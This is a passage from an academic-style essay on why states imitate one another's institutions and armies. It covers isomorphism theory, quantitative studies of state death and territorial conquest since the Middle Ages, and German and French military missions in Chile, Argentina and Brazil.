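Sociologists have found that organisations grow alike even when no one is trying to destroy them. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force making organisations more bureaucratic. They call the process of growing alike "isomorphism" and describe three ways it happens.

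The first route is coercion, where organisations conform because others they depend on, or the society around them, expect it. In Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, a retrospective on the essay, the two sociologists recall watching New York's public television station struggle after the Reagan administration cut its funding. The station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. States face similar pressure when a lender or an alliance attaches conditions to its help.

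Organisations follow the mimetic route when they are unsure of their goals or their technology and copy one that seems to be doing well. The Austrian army's bayonet charges after 1859 fit this description, since its officers had little chance to establish why the French had won. The charges also fit Waltz's account, because the officers feared losing again. The normative route depends on the professions. People with the same training tend to regard the same arrangements as correct and take them to each new employer. Military staff colleges with foreign students could spread a doctrine this way even if no war had suggested that it worked.

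Copying by these routes brings approval, money or relief from a difficult decision, but it need not make the copier better at its work. DiMaggio and Powell point out the resulting paradox that people rationally trying to change their organisations make them more and more alike.

Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, adds competition to these three mechanisms and argues that all four can keep institutions different as well as make them alike. Colonial powers, for example, were strong enough to reproduce their own institutions abroad but denied their colonial subjects the political rights that people had at home. Groups that draw resources from existing institutions also resist replacing them. And a strong outsider may not find local people able and willing to put its model into practice, as Western governments discovered when they tried to install democracy in the Middle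 East after military intervention. A theory that doesn't specify when power or uncertainty leads to imitation will therefore predict too much of it.

Japan had several motives for copying foreign institutions after 1868. Its leaders feared Western warships, and foreign governments had made their acceptance of Japan as a sovereign state partly conditional on institutional reform. Beckert notes that Japanese reformers took models for the army, the police and civil law from several European countries, partly to meet this demand and partly because they wanted a modern, industrial state. Fear, admiration and the wish for recognition each gave Japan a reason to copy, so the copying alone doesn't reveal which mattered most.

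### The newly discovered island

In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) apply the same reasoning to whole countries. They imagine explorers finding a society on an unknown island. The society would soon form a government with the usual ministries, gain recognition from other states and join the United Nations. Economists would measure its output and recommend policies, some without visiting. The islanders would become citizens with familiar rights, and experts would find and condemn familiar kinds of discrimination. Nobody would debate whether the islanders had souls, as Europeans once did about the peoples of the Americas, or rush to colonise them.

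One can forecast all this without knowing anything about the island, because its institutions would follow models that international organisations, professions and other governments already share. A government that adopts these models is following a script more than solving its own problems. In the 1950s, for instance, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, chose to report school enrolments in three stages: six years of primary school, then two stages of three years each. Many countries then organised their schools this way, generally without checking whether it suited them.

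Meyer and colleagues cite as evidence women's enrolment in universities, which rose rapidly everywhere at about the same time. Explanations based on economic need would have predicted much more growth in developed economies than elsewhere, and explanations based on local culture would have predicted growth in Western but not in Islamic countries.

The island would find it much easier to adopt the forms than to make them work. It could set up an education ministry in a week, but it would need decades to train teachers. Meyer and colleagues call this gap between form and practice "decoupling", and they expect it to be wide in poor countries, which write ambitious five-year plans and subsidise national airlines that they can't afford. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in weapons and armies. Decoupling helps to distinguish the theories, because a state that copies from fear should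 care whether the copy works, while one that copies for acceptance may be satisfied with the form alone.

In this account, a country that fails to conform suffers little harm. International bodies offer it advice and help, and its own citizens cite world standards when they criticize it. Even movements that reject Western modernity usually want schools, hospitals and a nation-state of their own.

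The theory is most convincing about schools, constitutions and ministries, where a poor choice seldom endangers the state. A census also costs much less than a fleet. The thought experiment assumes that nobody conquers the island. Meyer and colleagues attribute the island's safety to the accepted right of peoples to govern themselves, but it could also reflect the interests of the powers that would stop a conqueror. They suggest that the Second World War helped to create the global models that states copy and that the Cold War may have strengthened them. If so, power politics affects the island's future more than the thought experiment implies.

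### States that would rather deal with states

Meyer and Wendt start from a world that already consists of states. Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), asks how states came to dominate. The growth of trade in the late Middle Ages gave Europe several new kinds of political organisation. France was becoming a sovereign territorial state, northern Italy had city-states, and merchant towns around the Baltic had formed a league, the Hanse. It was not obvious which kind would win, since the Hanse was strong enough to defeat the king of Denmark in 1370.

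Spruyt's answer is partly about competition. Kings could gradually impose common coins, weights and courts, which made trade cheaper and taxes easier to collect, whereas each town in a league kept its own rules and hoped the others would pay for the common defence. But he also argues that sovereign states preferred partners like themselves. A king could make promises on behalf of everyone within his borders, while the Hanse had no borders and no authority that could bind all its towns. When the English government asked for a list of members, the league avoided giving one because a full list would have made every town liable for the others' debts and offences.

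Merchants and towns therefore had reasons to leave the league for the protection of a territorial ruler, and other rulers had reasons to organise themselves as sovereigns. The Hanse dwindled without a decisive defeat, and its last general assembly met in 1669. City-states lasted longer, and Venice survived until 1797. Towns under Venetian or Florentine rule remained poorly integrated, but to outsiders a city-state looked enough like a sovereign state, with a government that could negotiate and keep its agreements.

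Spruyt argues that recognition is itself a competitive advantage, and that a political unit can fail because others find it awkward to deal with. A neorealist can accept much of this and add that kings could keep their promises because they had the force to make their subjects obey. But military strength alone does not explain why states cared about the league's membership list. If Spruyt is right, recognised states should also outlast unrecognised ones, and later data on state survival suggest that they do.

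### The realist replies

Realists suspect that the norms of sovereignty hold where a strong state enforces them. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition drove it out in 1991. Wendt takes this as a sign that states now defend each other's right to exist, since most members of the coalition had no selfish stake in Kuwait. But the United States supplied most of the troops and had a strong interest in the region's oil.

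The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi similarly observes in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (2018) that peace among the western European states directly followed Germany's defeat and occupation and the start of American predominance. This agrees with Waltz's view that the peace owed much to American power. Some realists expected old rivalries to return after the Soviet Union collapsed. They did not return among European Union members, which favours Wendt, but American forces also stayed in Europe, so the two explanations remain hard to separate. A region whose protector had left would provide a clearer test.

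Low death rates may also hide a good deal of punishment. Fiammenghi cites Stephen Krasner's argument that powerful states can control weak ones with fewer resources than conquest requires. A state can keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations while a neighbour decides its foreign policy.

Fiammenghi's main objection is that no whole system of states ever shared one culture. He thinks Wendt confuses knowing the same things with accepting the same norms. In May 1940 the Belgian and German governments knew they were enemies, but Belgium had no wish to conquer anyone, and it seems odd to say Belgium shared Hitler's culture. The supposedly Lockean centuries included the wars of Louis XIV, the partitions of Poland, colonial conquest and two world wars. Wendt calls the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War "temporary regressions". Fiammenghi answers that they were temporary only because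 France and Germany lost, after both had come close to winning. Individual states also change too quickly to fit a culture that lasts for centuries. France mediated a peace between Austria and the Ottomans in 1739, and two years later it joined a war that threatened to break Austria up.

Fiammenghi adds that Waltz's argument does not require all states to be aggressive. Competition continues unless nearly all of them become permanently peaceful. In the weapons example, a state with the second set of payoffs will adopt the weapon whatever it expects others to do, and a neighbour that knows this must adopt it too, however peaceful it is. Fiammenghi notes that Wendt himself later argued that the world would stay unstable until a world state could hold great powers to account for their violence, which comes close to Waltz's position.

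These objections seriously weaken Wendt's division of history into periods. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that relations between states can differ greatly at the same time, as US relations with Canada and North Korea do. Wendt allows a culture to cover a single region, so his theory can still predict that how a state fares after falling behind will depend on its region. That prediction is less help to a state with one dangerous neighbour, because the state cannot choose the culture it lives in.

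### What each theory predicts

All these theories predict that states will grow more alike, so their growing similarity does not favour any one theory. The theories differ over which states copy first, whether the copies have to work, and what happens to states that refuse to copy.

| | Neorealism | Constructivism | Sociological institutionalism | Mutual recognition (Spruyt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
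| Who copies? | States exposed to strong rivals | States that see others as enemies, or that admire a model | Nearly all states, threatened or not, and new ones especially | Rulers and towns that need to deal with sovereign states |
| Whom? | The most successful military power | Whoever counts as successful at the time | Prestigious states, and models that professions and international bodies endorse | Established sovereign states |
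| What? | Whatever adds to fighting power | Practices that suit the role of enemy, rival or friend | Visible forms, often without the substance | Fixed borders and a government that can make binding promises |
| When? | Soon after a defeat or a rival's advance | When relations or standards of success change | At independence, or once a model has become standard | When trade and treaties require a reliable partner |
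| What happens to those who do not? | Defeat or loss of rank, and sometimes state death | Destruction among enemies, limited losses among rivals, little harm among friends | Criticism, advice and perhaps less aid, but rarely loss of independence | Others avoid dealing with them, and their members leave |

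## Counts of state death and what they show

If states that fall behind their rivals often disappear, lists of past states should show it. Scholars have compiled several such lists from old maps, diplomatic records and catalogues of wars, and all of them contain many dead states. The totals differ, mostly because the compilers defined "state" differently. Hardly anyone recorded whether the states that died had copied their rivals beforehand.

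### War and the size of states in early modern Europe

The American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, guns, fortresses and large armies made war more expensive from about 1490. Rulers had to raise taxes to pay for them and built up administrations to collect the money. Large states could afford more soldiers, took land from smaller states, and then had more people to tax for the next war. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 independent political units in 1500 and as few as 25 at the end of the First World War.

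In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) tested this with maps of every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could collect taxes and had its own executive. The German cities of Worms and Lübeck therefore entered his data in 1184 and 1226, when they won the right to tax, although both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. The county of Nassau became two states in 1255, when two brothers divided it, and four after 1303.

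On these maps the average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as Tilly would expect. But a few very large states, such as Russia, raise the average. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly less than the area of Malta.

Small states also lasted longer. Abramson compared a state bigger than three quarters of the others with one bigger than only a quarter. If both had already survived for a century, the larger was about a third less likely to survive the next period. He found the same relationship before, during and after the "military revolution", the spread of siege guns, drilled infantry and costly fortifications that historians usually place somewhere between 1450 and 1800. These changes should have favoured large states. He argues that states could hire soldiers before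 mass conscription, and trading cities had the money to do so. In the fifteenth century Venice took in 60% more revenue than France. In 1295 Genoa raised 40,000 men, nearly three times as many as the French army had at the end of the Hundred Years War.

Abramson then asked why some regions had so many small states. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and found that a doubling of the urban population went with roughly 14 to 20% more states. But small states may have helped towns grow, so he used changes in temperature to estimate the effect of towns on the number of states. Over the centuries, temperatures moved towards the best level for growing wheat in some places and away from it in others. Rulers could not control these changes, which affected how large a town the local harvest could feed. Using only the urban growth predicted by temperature, Abramson estimated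 that doubling the urban population added between 0.37 and 0.88 of a state per square.

This method works only if temperature affected the number of states solely through towns. But good harvests might also have enriched rural lords, who could spend the money on defying their kings. Abramson got similar results after controlling for income per head, which partly addresses this concern. He interprets the results to mean that wealthy townspeople were strong enough to keep kings out, so large states formed mainly on the edges of Europe, where towns were few.

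Abramson compared the sizes of states but did not match them with wars. In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) combined his border data for 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. For every pair of states, they calculated how much land passed from one to the other in each five-year period and checked whether the two had just fought on opposite sides.

They also measured how concentrated Europe's territory was. They took each state's share of the total area, squared it, and added up the squares:

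concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The sum is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, although the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

Concentration can rise while the typical state shrinks. Suppose ten states in an imaginary Europe each hold a tenth of the land, so concentration is 0.10. Two of them conquer their neighbours until each holds 40%, and the remaining 20% breaks up into twenty states of 1% each. Concentration has more than tripled, to about 0.32, but there are now 22 states and the median one is a tenth of its former size. Abramson describes the typical state and Cederman's team describes the typical piece of land, and both descriptions largely fit the same continent.

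The two studies also agree that large states died more often than small ones overall, but Cederman and colleagues found that this was true only in peacetime. Many of those peacetime deaths happened because one ruling family inherited another's lands or married into them. In wartime, small states were far more likely to die. A merger by marriage isn't evidence of military weakness, so the wartime pattern is the better guide to the effects of competition.

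War also helped the strong to grow. When two states fought, the larger gained land much faster than in peacetime, and states that had conquered before tended to conquer more. The second finding is less secure, because it held when the researchers compared each pair of states only with itself over time, but was no longer measurable when they did the same for single states. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war, while France, between 1490 and 1790, gained somewhat more land peacefully than by fighting.

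This is good evidence that war enlarged the great powers, but much weaker evidence that states had to copy each other, because neither data set records who copied what. Cederman and colleagues give examples of copying, such as Peter the Great, who westernised his army while fighting the Swedes and later used it to take Livonia, but they do not measure how often such reforms helped. They also cite Huang and Kang, who argue that in East Asia during the first millennium, states formed more through emulation and learning than through conquest. If they are right, states can become alike without the harsh selection that Tilly described.

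The dispute over Europe also depends on what one counts as a state. Europe appears to consolidate if one leaves out the city-states and to stay fragmented if one includes them, according to *What Counts as a State?* (2026), CDDRL's account of a Stanford seminar by the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse. Including Russia and the Ottoman Empire makes states look larger over time. Grzymala-Busse concluded that the evidence for steady consolidation is weaker than Tilly's followers think, but that this does not prove their critics right.

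### Which states have died since 1816

Diplomatic records make state deaths easier to count in the modern period. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, was the first to study these deaths systematically. She asked whether states survive because of what they do, as neorealists would expect, or because of where they are. Like Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) in *When States Die*, she defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, so a state can lose a province or its ruler and still survive.

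Her sample came from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars and states. It included countries that had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic recognition, or a seat in the League of Nations or the United Nations. According to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on the article, 50 of the 202 states died between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them by violence.

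Fazal used a survival model of the kind that medical researchers apply to patients. It estimates a state's risk of dying in a given year, if it has lasted that long, and how much each characteristic multiplies the risk:

risk = baseline × exp(b₁ × buffer + b₂ × power + b₃ × allies + b₄ × after 1945)

The estimated risk of violent state death was about 2.4 times as high for buffer states, which lie between two rivals, as for other states. After 1945, the risk fell to about 6% of its earlier level. Neither military and economic power nor alliances had a statistically clear effect.

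Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary state before 1945 had a 0.5% chance of dying violently each year. Its chance over fifty years would be about 22%. A buffer state with the same power and allies would have a yearly chance of 1.2% and a fifty-year chance of about 45%. After 1945, the ordinary state's fifty-year chance would be about 1.5%.

Fazal argues that buffer states are in danger because the rivals on either side do not trust each other. Each rival might prefer the country between them to stay independent, but fears that the other will seize it first, and neither can make a believable promise to hold back. Her main example is the partition of Poland. Polish reformers tried to catch up with their neighbours by voting to enlarge the army and then, in 1791, adopting a constitution that strengthened the government. Russia invaded the following year. For a state in this position,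 trying to copy its neighbours can hasten the attack it is meant to prevent.

Location also mattered in her second case, the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1916. The United States feared that Germany might gain a foothold in the Caribbean, and the Dominican government could do little about either country.

These results are awkward for neorealists, who hold that states protect themselves by arming and by finding allies. The finding on alliances is easier to reconcile with their view. Threatened states seek allies more eagerly than safe ones, so allied states may start out in greater danger. Alliances could therefore save many states even if allied states survive no more often, on average, than states without allies.

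The same problem would affect a study of emulation. States usually reform their armies because they feel threatened. Even if reform helped them a great deal, reformers might die as often as states that never needed to reform.

Fazal did not measure emulation. Her index of power combines measures including soldiers, military spending, steel production and population. Nineteenth-century China, with its enormous population and outdated army, could therefore score far higher than a much smaller country with modern rifles and a general staff. Her finding counts against the idea that large resources keep a state alive. To test the claim about copying, someone would have to record which states had adopted the leading military practices each year and add that to the model.

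### Why the published totals differ

Other totals seem to contradict the ones in Fazal's article. Jason Sharman cites 50 of 206 states as conquered and only 15 as permanently eliminated. Fazal writes in her 2007 book, *State Death*, that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

| Count | What it includes | Deaths | Share of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal, 2004 | All deaths, including mergers and dissolutions | 50 of 202 | 25% |
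| Fazal, 2004 | Violent deaths only | 35 of 202 | 17% |
| Sharman | Conquests | 50 of 206 | 24% |
| Sharman | Conquered states that never returned | 15 of 206 | 7% |

"Nearly half" and "a quarter" are compatible because they are shares of different groups. "Nearly half" refers only to states that existed in 1816, including the Italian and German kingdoms and duchies that disappeared when those countries unified. "A quarter" refers to every state that has existed since 1816. Many of these became independent after 1945, when state death was rare, so they add many states to the total but few deaths.

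The two figures of 50 cover different sets of deaths. In Fazal's article, 50 is the total and includes peaceful mergers. Sharman's 50 are all conquests, so they almost certainly come from Fazal's book, *State Death*, for which she revised the Correlates of War list, as an appendix explains. Sharman's much lower figure of 15 leaves out states that were later restored. For example, Germany conquered Poland, Norway and Belgium between 1939 and 1940, but all three existed as states again after 1945.

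Which total to use depends on the argument. Selection by elimination requires states to disappear for good, and 15 permanent conquests in almost two centuries is very few. The higher total is more relevant to selection by learning, because a government deciding whether to reform its army would fear five years of foreign occupation even if it knew that independence would return.

### Peoples and territories left off the lists

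These totals leave out most of the political units that European empires conquered, because other states had never recognised them. Strang (1991), in *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, compared their fate with that of recognised states. The history of state death looks far more violent when it includes unrecognised political units such as Asante and Zululand.

Even for Europe, the count depends heavily on this choice. Strang notes that Tilly, in a 1975 essay, put the number of European polities in the sixteenth century at about 500. Tilly's later book gave a figure of 200.

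Strang's main finding is that recognised polities were much less likely to become colonies than unrecognised ones. They were also much less likely than dependent territories to merge or dissolve. He thinks the balance of power cannot easily explain this, and attributes it to how states in the Western diplomatic community treated each other. They made treaties and exchanged ambassadors with other members, but felt free to claim territory outside the community. This is what we would expect from Spruyt's argument about mutual recognition.

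A realist can answer that recognition often followed strength. In 1896 Ethiopia's army, which had bought large numbers of modern rifles, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa, and the defeat led Italy to recognise Ethiopian independence. But recognition did not save Ethiopia in 1936, when Italy conquered it even though it was a member of the League of Nations. Similarly, the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 even though Hawaii had a written constitution and treaties with the leading European powers.

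Including the colonised polities strengthens the neorealist case, since most of them faced invaders with much better weapons. But these cases provide little evidence about the effects of choosing not to copy a rival. Few of their rulers had turned down modern artillery that they could have bought, manned and supplied. Most could not get it in time or could not get enough of it.

Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, widens the definition further, to any political body that controls a populated territory. This adds what he calls "territorial contenders", which lack diplomatic recognition. In a review, Gleditsch cites Somaliland and rebels who can keep the government out of their territory as examples, and notes that Lemke's data go back to 1810. More kinds of events also count as state death under this definition. Lemke treats Somalia as having died in 1991, when its government collapsed without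 foreign conquest.

In this much larger population, Lemke finds that strong states were no less likely to die than weak ones, and that states that won conflicts did not survive longer. This result is harder for neorealists to dismiss than Fazal's similar one. Contenders have no seat at the United Nations and few treaties to protect them, so strength should matter more for their survival than for anyone else's. But many contenders are rebels whose main enemy is the government they defy, so their fate may be better evidence about civil war than about competition between states.

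### Three very small states

Sharman instead studied very small states, doing fieldwork in Nauru, St Kitts and Nevis, and the Seychelles. If competition eliminates states that cannot keep up, countries of this size should disappear first. Nauru is an island of 21 square kilometres with about 12,000 people and no army. Phosphate mining once made it very rich, but its governments lost most of the money, and by the early 2000s it was close to bankruptcy. It still kept its independence and its vote at the United Nations.

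Sharman concluded that, since nobody was threatening to eliminate such countries, selection cannot explain why they have the same institutions as large ones. They have ministries, courts and embassies because sovereign states are supposed to have them. This supports the sociologists' account of copying for acceptance. Foreign mercenaries did attack the Seychelles in 1981, but they aimed to replace the president, not to end the country's independence.

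Nauru's survival has at least two other possible explanations. Its phosphate is largely gone, so there is little left to take, and Australia looks after its defence. Protection seems to have mattered in the past. Japan occupied the island in 1942, when Australia administered it but the Allies could not defend it, and deported most of the population. Survival data count today's Nauru as a weak state that survived, but they cannot show whether weakness is harmless or whether a stronger country's navy makes up for it.

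This uncertainty affects every weak state with a protector. The protector has to keep up with its rivals even if the small state doesn't, so the small state's safety may depend on competition between other states. Its survival is therefore good evidence that a particular country can do without an army, but poor evidence that all countries could.

### Conquest after 1945

The largest effect in Fazal's results is the drop in the risk of violent state death after 1945. The multiplier of 0.06 means the risk was about seventeen times as high before then. Such deaths became very rare, though South Vietnam disappeared in 1975 and Iraq held Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991.

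Many scholars attribute the change to a norm against conquest, the rule that states may not take each other's territory by force. Fazal's article also considers the stable rivalry of two superpowers and the growing difficulty of governing an occupied population. Her book puts most weight on the norm and on the United States, which promoted the norm and had the power to enforce it. She warned in 2007 that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

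The political scientist Mark Zacher counted territorial conflicts since 1648, and *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reprints his figures. The last two columns are calculated from those figures by division.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts after which territory changed hands | Share | Changes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
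| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

After 1945, conflicts between states ended with the old border kept or restored far more often than before. Territory still changed hands by force about as many times per decade as in the nineteenth century, but there were many more states, so the danger to any one of them was much lower.

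*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) covers attempts at conquest as well as successes. It finds that attempts to conquer whole states declined sharply, while attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than earlier studies had suggested. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small place quickly and hoped that the other side would not think it worth a war, which Altman calls a fait accompli. The usual target has few inhabitants and no garrison.

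Argentina's landing on the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows how such a gamble can go wrong. The islands had fewer than 2,000 people and a few dozen British marines, and the Argentine government did not expect Britain to send a fleet across the Atlantic to recover them.

Altman argues that conquest declined because war did, and not the other way round. If governments had come to regard all forcible border changes as illegitimate, seizures of small, empty places should also have declined, but they did not. The risk of a major war seems to hold governments back, and factors other than a norm against conquest, such as nuclear weapons, could explain that risk. His argument is persuasive about small seizures but less so about the conquest of whole states, because a norm could make large conquests riskier by bringing other countries to the victim's aid.

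His later work examines why attackers take such places. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the material value of the land nor the ethnicity of its people explains most attempts to seize territory since 1945. They suggest that officers often want to be seen seizing territory because it helps their careers. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*, describes data on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and gives similar motives, including domestic politics. If that is right, many attacks have little to do with whether the victim had fallen behind in technology. The attacker chooses an undefended place, and even a modern army can't defend everywhere.

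Lemke doubts the norm for another reason. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), his chapter in *How States Die*, covers only the developing world. He found that state death became less likely there after 1945 for unrecognised contenders, but he found no such decline for recognised states. A norm between sovereign states should produce the reverse. This suggests that the drop in Fazal's data comes largely from richer countries, above all in Europe, where Germany and the Soviet Union had eliminated many states within a few years. Peace in Europe after 1945 has several possible causes, including the American troops stationed there.

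Border changes since the First World War have also tended to make states smaller. *The Incredible Shrinking State* (Lake and O'Mahony, 2004) finds that the average state nearly doubled in size between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank during the twentieth century. Cederman and colleagues' measure of territorial concentration in Europe stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century, but had fallen to 0.17 after the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Europe had last been so fragmented in the early seventeenth century. *Nationalism and the Puzzle of Reversing State Size* (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift to smaller states mainly to ethnic nationalism, which breaks up multiethnic states from within and makes conquered people harder to rule. Tilly's argument that war favours ever larger states does not explain this shift.

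### The norm since Russia's attack on Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In an interview with E-International Relations that year (*Tanisha Fazal*, 2014), Fazal said she was not surprised and described Ukraine as a buffer state between Russia and NATO. She was interested that Russia had sent soldiers without insignia and appealed to self-determination, as if it still wanted to seem law-abiding. She thought such violations "at the edges of the norm" were very dangerous for the norm's future, and guessed that the West would have reacted more strongly if Russia had tried to take all of Ukraine.

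Russia made that attempt in February 2022. Its army failed to take Kyiv, and Western governments sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money. Ukraine was a buffer state with a much stronger neighbour and no formal ally, and it had given up the nuclear arms on its soil in the 1990s, but it survived the first assault. Cederman and colleagues, writing within a year of the invasion, took Russia's difficulties as a reminder that norms and nationalism make large conquests very hard. Ukrainian resistance and foreign arms explain at least as much, although the norm against conquest may have made the arms easier to get.

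Russia's war in Ukraine was unusual for its time because Russia took large regions that other states recognised as Ukrainian, whereas most recent seizures involve small outlying areas or places already in dispute. *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025) calls the invasion an outlier but argues that the norm against conquest is crumbling. The greatest danger, it argues, is a settlement that lets Russia keep the land with international recognition, since that might tempt other powers to try the same.

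Öztürk, in a review of *Shifting Grounds*, lists other signs of strain: the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2020, Israel's move into Gaza in 2023, the border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025, and President Trump's statements about Greenland, Panama and Canada. Trump's statements are particularly relevant to Fazal's theory, in which the norm depends on American support. Threats from the United States could therefore weaken it more than similar threats from a country that had never enforced it.

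Goettlich thinks people who fear a return to the nineteenth century have misunderstood that period. European states often took land from each other within Europe, but between 1815 and 1914 they never conquered each other's colonies. In 1898, for example, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France withdrew without a war. The same governments brutally conquered African and Asian peoples. They respected colonial borders because they recognised each other as "civilised" and denied that status to the people they ruled.

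He concludes that restraints on conquest are more likely to change than to vanish. If they change, it matters whom they protect and from what. The present rule mainly forbids annexation, and Fazal has argued that it encourages powerful states to replace other states' governments instead of taking their territory. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and removed its government but did not annex any territory.

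Goettlich's history is less reassuring for weak states than his conclusion might suggest. The nineteenth-century rules protected recognised states, not the unrecognised polities that Strang studied. If governments again decide case by case whose borders to respect, a state could lose its protection without changing its behaviour. Pre-1945 data would then be a better guide to its risks than data from the quiet decades since, and in the pre-1945 data a position between two rivals predicted violent death better than weakness did. While the present rules hold, a state that falls behind is more likely to lose an unguarded island or a strip of borderland, or to have a stronger power choose its government, than to die, and Fazal's lists would usually count it as a survivor.

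## Case studies of armies that copied foreign models

Lists of dead states don't record whether their governments had copied their rivals. Historians can find this out from army records, and can often tell which officers wanted to copy a rival and whom they feared. But they can study only a few countries closely.

These records should differ depending on whether a state copied a foreign army because it feared its rivals or because it wanted acceptance. Historians can look for the difference in when the state reformed, which model it chose, and how well the borrowed practice suited the wars it might face.

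### Chile, Argentina and Brazil

The political scientist João Resende-Santos (2007) turned Waltz's scattered remarks on imitation into a fuller theory in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, and tried it out on three South American rivals. Zuo Xiying (左, 2010), in *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, a Chinese study of elites and military imitation, sets out the theory as five propositions:

- States copy foreign armies to make themselves safer from an outside threat.
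- Copying is a form of balancing.
- The competition never settles, so states have to keep adjusting.
- States prefer models that have proved themselves.
- The timing, speed and extent of copying depend on how intense the competition is.

The last proposition partly fills the gap Waltz left when he declined to predict how fast or how closely states would copy. It can also be tested, since a badly threatened state that delayed for no good reason, or a safe state that hurried, would count against it.

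South American armies in the 1870s were small and poorly trained. They filled their ranks in wartime by seizing men from the streets and villages, and officers rose through political connections. As late as 1893, Argentina's war ministry reported that only about 30 of its 1,400 officers had advanced training or had graduated from a military academy.

Chile reformed first, although it had just defeated Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879 to 1884 and taken their nitrate provinces. The fighting had exposed serious failures of organisation, and the conquest had made Chile less secure because its neighbours now resented it. The losers wanted their land back, and many Chileans expected a war with Argentina. According to the historian Andrew Kirkendall, in a review excerpted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Resende-Santos's main achievement is showing how strongly the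 three countries' fears of one another drove their reforms.

In 1885 the Chilean government hired Emil Körner, a captain in the German army, to teach at the military school in Santiago. Chile then opened a war academy, bought Krupp artillery and 100,000 Mauser rifles, and sent 130 officers to Germany between 1895 and 1913. In 1900 it became the first country in the region to introduce universal military service. According to *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (Resende-Santos 2007), Chile imported the Prussian system wholesale and set a standard that its neighbours had to measure themselves against.

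Argentina relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began its reforms. *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* (Resende-Santos 2007) rules out lack of money as the reason. Argentina was one of the richest countries in the world, and its economy grew by about 5% a year between 1870 and 1914. In 1896 the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that "it is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past". The two countries came close to war several times between 1898 and 1902. Argentina hired a German mission in 1899 and introduced conscription in 1901, a year after Chile. By 1910 it could field 250,000 men.

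Brazil took the longest, although its first two presidents after the monarchy fell in 1889 were army officers who knew how poor their forces were. Kirkendall blames civilians' distrust of the army and a national government too weak to stop the states from obstructing compulsory service. São Paulo and Minas Gerais had little reason to want a strong federal army, since their militias were better trained than the federal troops. São Paulo hired French instructors in 1906, more than a decade before the national army did.

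| | Chile | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main foreign model | Germany | Germany | Germany before 1914, then France |
| First large mission | 1895, after Körner's arrival in 1885 | 1899 | 1919 |
| Conscription law | 1900 | 1901 | 1908, first applied in 1916 |
| Rival it watched | Argentina, Peru and Bolivia | Chile | Argentina |
| Main obstacle | Few after the civil war of 1891 | Confidence in the old army | State governments and civilian distrust |

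The order in which the three countries reformed their armies fits the theory well. Chile, which had enemies on two sides, went first. Argentina followed when Chile's new army alarmed it, and Brazil, the furthest from the quarrel, went last. But Brazil's federal politics would probably have delayed reform even under a greater threat, so its lateness doesn't show whether politics or the weaker threat mattered more.

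Argentina's choice of model is stronger evidence for the theory. Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its close ties to Chile, yet their government hired Germans. A state that cared mainly about friendship or national pride would have looked elsewhere. Peru is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it hired French officers in 1896 although France had lost to Prussia in 1871. Peru may have been unwilling to seek help from the Germans who had trained the army of its enemy, Chile. But Camacho Arango (2011), in *Síntesis y perspectiva de los estudios de transferencias militares europeas en Suramérica*, suggests that Germany may also have lost interest in Peru, where a German instructor had worked in the 1880s until the government that employed him fell.

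Brazil's French military mission of 1919 also has two possible explanations. France had just won a world war, so it was again a proven model. The Treaty of Versailles also barred Germany from sending military missions abroad, so Brazil could not have chosen a German one. Theories of imitation usually focus on what the imitating state wants, but Germany and France had their own reasons to offer or refuse help, including arms sales and the hope of allies in a future war.

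### Spiked helmets and enemies at home

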